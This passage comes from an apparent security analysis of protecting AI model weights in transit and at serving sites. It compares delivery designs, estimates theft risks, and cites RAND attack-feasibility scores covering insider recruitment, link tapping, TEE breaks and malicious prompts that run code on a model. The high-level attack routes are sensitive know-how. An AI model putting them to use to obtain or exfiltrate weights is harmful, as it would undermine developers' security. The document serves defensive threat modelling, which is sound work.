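| An intruder in the export station | Also needs the drive | Also needs one package | Also needs one package | Also needs one package |
| An intruder in the key broker | No broker | Also needs one package (the HSM acts as the broker) | Also needs one package | Also needs two more brokers and one package |
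| Someone with physical access to a serving machine | Also needs a corrupt escort | Enough alone | Enough alone | Also needs a corrupt escort |

With a site key, an administrator who copies the serving machines' credential can send the weights out over the site's fast link. Attestation prevents this, but whoever manages the broker can change its policy to approve a fake machine. Splitting the key among five custodians takes away that person's ability to release the weights this way.

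Intercepting the package is never enough on its own, because the package is encrypted. In the link design, an attacker who taps the cable must also break both link encryptors. In a cloud region, the attacker may not need to tap the cable, because the cloud company's administrators can copy the encrypted package from disk.

An intruder in the export station needs the same second item in all three designs that send a package to another site. Splitting the data key doesn't help, because the station creates that key and can hide a copy of it in the package before the split. Adding a second encryption machine from another supplier would force the attacker to compromise that machine too.

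The last row assumes the person has time to open the server and can carry a storage device out of the building. The TEE in the cloud region would do little to stop this person, since researchers have broken current TEEs with equipment costing under $1,000.

A sixth attacker could work entirely from outside by sending a request that exploits a flaw in the serving software. In the two designs with fast public links, that flaw alone could be enough to steal the weights, because the software can read them and the link can carry them out. The outbound limits in the other two designs would make the theft take months or years.

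### An illustrative calculation

The table doesn't show how likely each compromise is. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the following numbers only illustrate how the risks combine.

The earlier example had ten serving sites and 240 deliveries a year. Suppose each delivery has a 0.001 percent chance of leading to theft, or one in 100,000, and each serving site has a 1 percent chance per year. If all these risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft is

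deliveries: 1 − 0.99999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24 percent

serving sites: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent.

Under these assumptions, serving is about 40 times as risky as delivery. That is plausible because a package is in transit for little more than a day and stays encrypted, while a serving machine holds unencrypted weights all year.

Each site receives 24 deliveries a year, so deliveries are the larger risk only if one delivery is more than 1/24 as risky as a year of serving at one site, or above about 0.04 percent here. Half of the deliveries are adapters, which are useless to a thief without the main weights. Counting only the 120 deliveries of full weights lowers the yearly risk from deliveries to 0.12 percent and raises the threshold to about 0.08 percent.

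Making deliveries perfectly safe would lower the combined risk only from 9.8 to 9.6 percent. Closing five of the ten sites would lower it to 5.0 percent and halve the number of deliveries.

The one leak that Nevo describes in detail also started with a recipient. In 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer posted online a model that Mistral had distributed to its customers. This is weak evidence about state attackers, because Mistral had only lightly protected the model, and a state that copied a package in transit would keep quiet about it.

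### One compromise that exposes every delivery

All packages come from the same export station, so the deliveries are not separate risks, although the calculation treats them that way. An attacker who controls the station can leak the key to every later package and then copy whichever package is easiest to reach. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections that looked separate. If the intrusion stayed hidden for 14 months, as the SolarWinds attack did, it would expose 14 monthly releases and 280 deliveries.

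Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance per year that an attacker compromises the station and copies at least one package. The yearly risk from deliveries rises from 0.24 percent to

1 − 0.99 × 0.9976 ≈ 1.2 percent.

The station now accounts for most of the risk, so making each delivery ten times safer would lower the total only to about 1.0 percent.

With a single key broker, an attacker who steals the master key can decrypt every delivery they have recorded, including those from years earlier. In the site-key design, each HSM can open only the 24 packages sent to its own site. But every site receives the same weights, so an attacker needs to compromise only one HSM to get them.

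A state may also be able to break several products at once. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that layered defenses work well against an attacker who knows one or two unreported flaws, but much less well against one who knows 50 or 100. He said Chinese rules require researchers and companies with any presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Capable attackers can also break into the channels that researchers use to report flaws to vendors. An attacker with access to either source could know of flaws in both encryptors on a link, even if unrelated companies made them.

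Encryption methods can share a weakness. Nevo's example is differential cryptanalysis, which breaks the vast majority of encryption methods designed before it became known. Academic researchers discovered it in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known since the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency had known even earlier and persuaded the company to keep it secret. If a state had a similar secret method against AES today, it could break two AES encryptors even if they came from different suppliers. Using a different algorithm in each layer would protect against this.

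Common causes instead lower the chance of theft when the attacker needs only one of several targets. Suppose the 1 percent risk at each serving site comes entirely from one flaw in software that all ten sites use. The attacker either knows the flaw or doesn't, so the chance of theft is 1 percent rather than 9.6 percent. Serving would then be slightly less risky than delivery with a shared export station. Much of the gap in risk between serving and delivery therefore comes from assuming that the sites fail independently.

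### Which branches are realistic?

In 2024, RAND asked experts how feasible each of its 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores for the methods that matter most to these designs.

| Step in the attack | RAND's category | Criminals and insiders | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
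|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe or persuade an employee | Human intelligence | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Get an agent hired | Human intelligence | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Corrupt equipment or services from a supplier | Supply chain | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Find a less secure copy of the data | Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tap a communications link | Access to data or networks | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Get into an isolated network | Access to data or networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
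| Run code by sending the model a malicious prompt | AI-specific | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reach a sensitive machine in person | Physical access | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Break into tamper-resistant hardware | Physical access | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Obtain secret material that a security protocol depends on | Undermining access control | 2 | 2 | 3 |

RAND's scores rate the chance that an attack brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, so the 5 for bribery should fall at a company that vets its staff and requires two people for every export. If a method targets a specific defense, RAND assumed that the victim had it. The 4 for isolated networks, which means a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, therefore already assumes isolation.

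An export station should be harder to break into than the average isolated network, because it does one narrow task and staff turn it off between releases. Nobody knows how much harder, and the 1 percent used above could easily be too low for an SL5 attacker.

The developer should also assume that this attacker can get a copy of the package. RAND gave top-priority operations a 5 for wiretaps, and a state that can't tap the link may be able to recruit someone who handles the drives or disks. A design listed in the table as one where an intruder "also needs one package" is therefore little better than one where the intrusion alone is enough. Having to compromise two more key brokers is a much more serious obstacle.

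Intelligence officers usually recruit insiders more subtly than by offering money for secrets. Nevo says they often invent a story that fits the target's beliefs. They might tell an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive that the information will go to a journalist. They may also ask for small favors, then later threaten to reveal that the employee did them. An employee who would refuse a bribe may still help, so a single insider is a realistic threat even at a company with loyal staff.

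Evidence since 2024 supports some of the scores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a follow-up in July 2026, based largely on a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts. The experts ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They considered attacks through the software supply chain highly feasible for every class of attacker, but thought compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for weak attackers. The follow-up covers the techniques behind models, which people can reveal in conversation. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of weights, so the ranking probably overstates the importance of human sources for stealing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that real campaigns usually combine several methods, so a design shouldn't rely on an attacker using only one.

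RAND's score of 1 for criminals against tamper-resistant hardware now looks too low for ordinary server processors, given the cheap attacks on TEEs. It may still be right for an HSM that erases its keys when someone opens it.

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed most about wiretaps, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, the categories most relevant to a delivery. Some thought that Security Level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo thinks known breaches disprove the optimistic view, but that the pessimists also overstate their case, because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. RAND warns that its estimates may be too low, partly because many interviewees said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

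### Which rankings survive a tenfold error?

A figure such as 0.001 percent is a guess, and calculating with guesses makes them look more precise than they are. This is a good reason not to rely on the totals. The ranking of the risks may still be useful if it stays the same when the guesses are wrong by a factor of ten.

| Assumption | Yearly risk from deliveries | Yearly risk from ten serving sites | Larger risk |
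|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.24% | 9.6% | Serving |
| Each delivery is ten times riskier | 2.4% | 9.6% | Serving |
| Each site is ten times safer | 0.24% | 1.0% | Serving |
| Both of these changes | 2.4% | 1.0% | Deliveries |
| Original values, plus a 1% station risk | 1.2% | 9.6% | Serving |
| Original values, plus a 10% station risk | 10.2% | 9.6% | Deliveries, narrowly |

Serving remains the larger risk if delivery is ten times as risky as estimated or the serving sites are a tenth as risky, but not if both are true. The ranking also changes if the export station's risk is 10 percent instead of 1 percent, which is quite possible given RAND's score for isolated networks. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that couriers and cables pose less risk than the serving sites, but not that the export station does.

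If the sites are less secure than assumed, serving looks even riskier. If each site has a 10 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft across all sites is 65 percent. Deliveries then become the larger risk only if the chance of theft is above about 0.44 percent per delivery.

The benefit of splitting a key also depends on how secure each broker is by itself. At the 5 percent chance of compromise assumed earlier, requiring three of five shares cuts the risk of theft to 0.12 percent. If each broker's true chance of compromise is 50 percent, the risk is 50 percent with or without splitting. Above 50 percent, a split key is easier to steal than a whole one, because the attacker can succeed by compromising any of ten groups of three brokers.

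Some designs can be compared without any estimates. Compromising two machines can't be easier than compromising only the first, so adding a second encryption machine at the export station can't make theft easier as long as it doesn't create a new way in. Similarly, removing a serving site can't increase the risk if the other sites stay the same.

The site-key design requires the developer to trust whoever runs the serving machines, while the link with attestation requires it to trust whoever runs the broker. Which design is safer depends on who those people are and how closely others supervise them.

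### How urgent fixes lead to exceptions

A secure procedure protects the weights only if people follow it, and they are most likely to skip steps in an emergency. Suppose someone discovers that a widely used model helps people make weapons, and fixing it requires new weights. Couriers need just over a day to reach the farthest site. A manager may decide this is too long and send the file over an ordinary connection with one approval.

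If emergency exceptions happen twice a year and each carries a 1 percent risk of theft, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0 percent, about eight times the combined risk of the 240 regular deliveries in the original calculation. RAND scored the use of less secure alternative access schemes at 4 for top-priority operations. An attacker can also cause an emergency, for example by publishing a way around the model's safeguards, and then watch for the hurried transfer.

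The guidance conflicts on how to weigh security against an urgent need to act. Thiergart and colleagues include NIST's advice that organizations consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. RAND's Level 5 benchmark puts security far ahead of availability and would bar engineers from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in production.

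The link design can deliver a fix within hours, which is an advantage over the other designs. A developer that uses couriers should plan a faster procedure that keeps every approval, for example by having reserve approvers and couriers on call. Sites can switch the model off until the fix arrives. The purpose-built facility may need longer if the fix also changes its software, so its users have to accept in advance that the model may be unavailable for days.

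On-site serving can deliver a fix quickly because the drive only has to cross the building. But after a long outage at the only site, managers may want a backup copy in a commercial data center. Attacking a less secure copy is one of the routes that RAND scored at 5.
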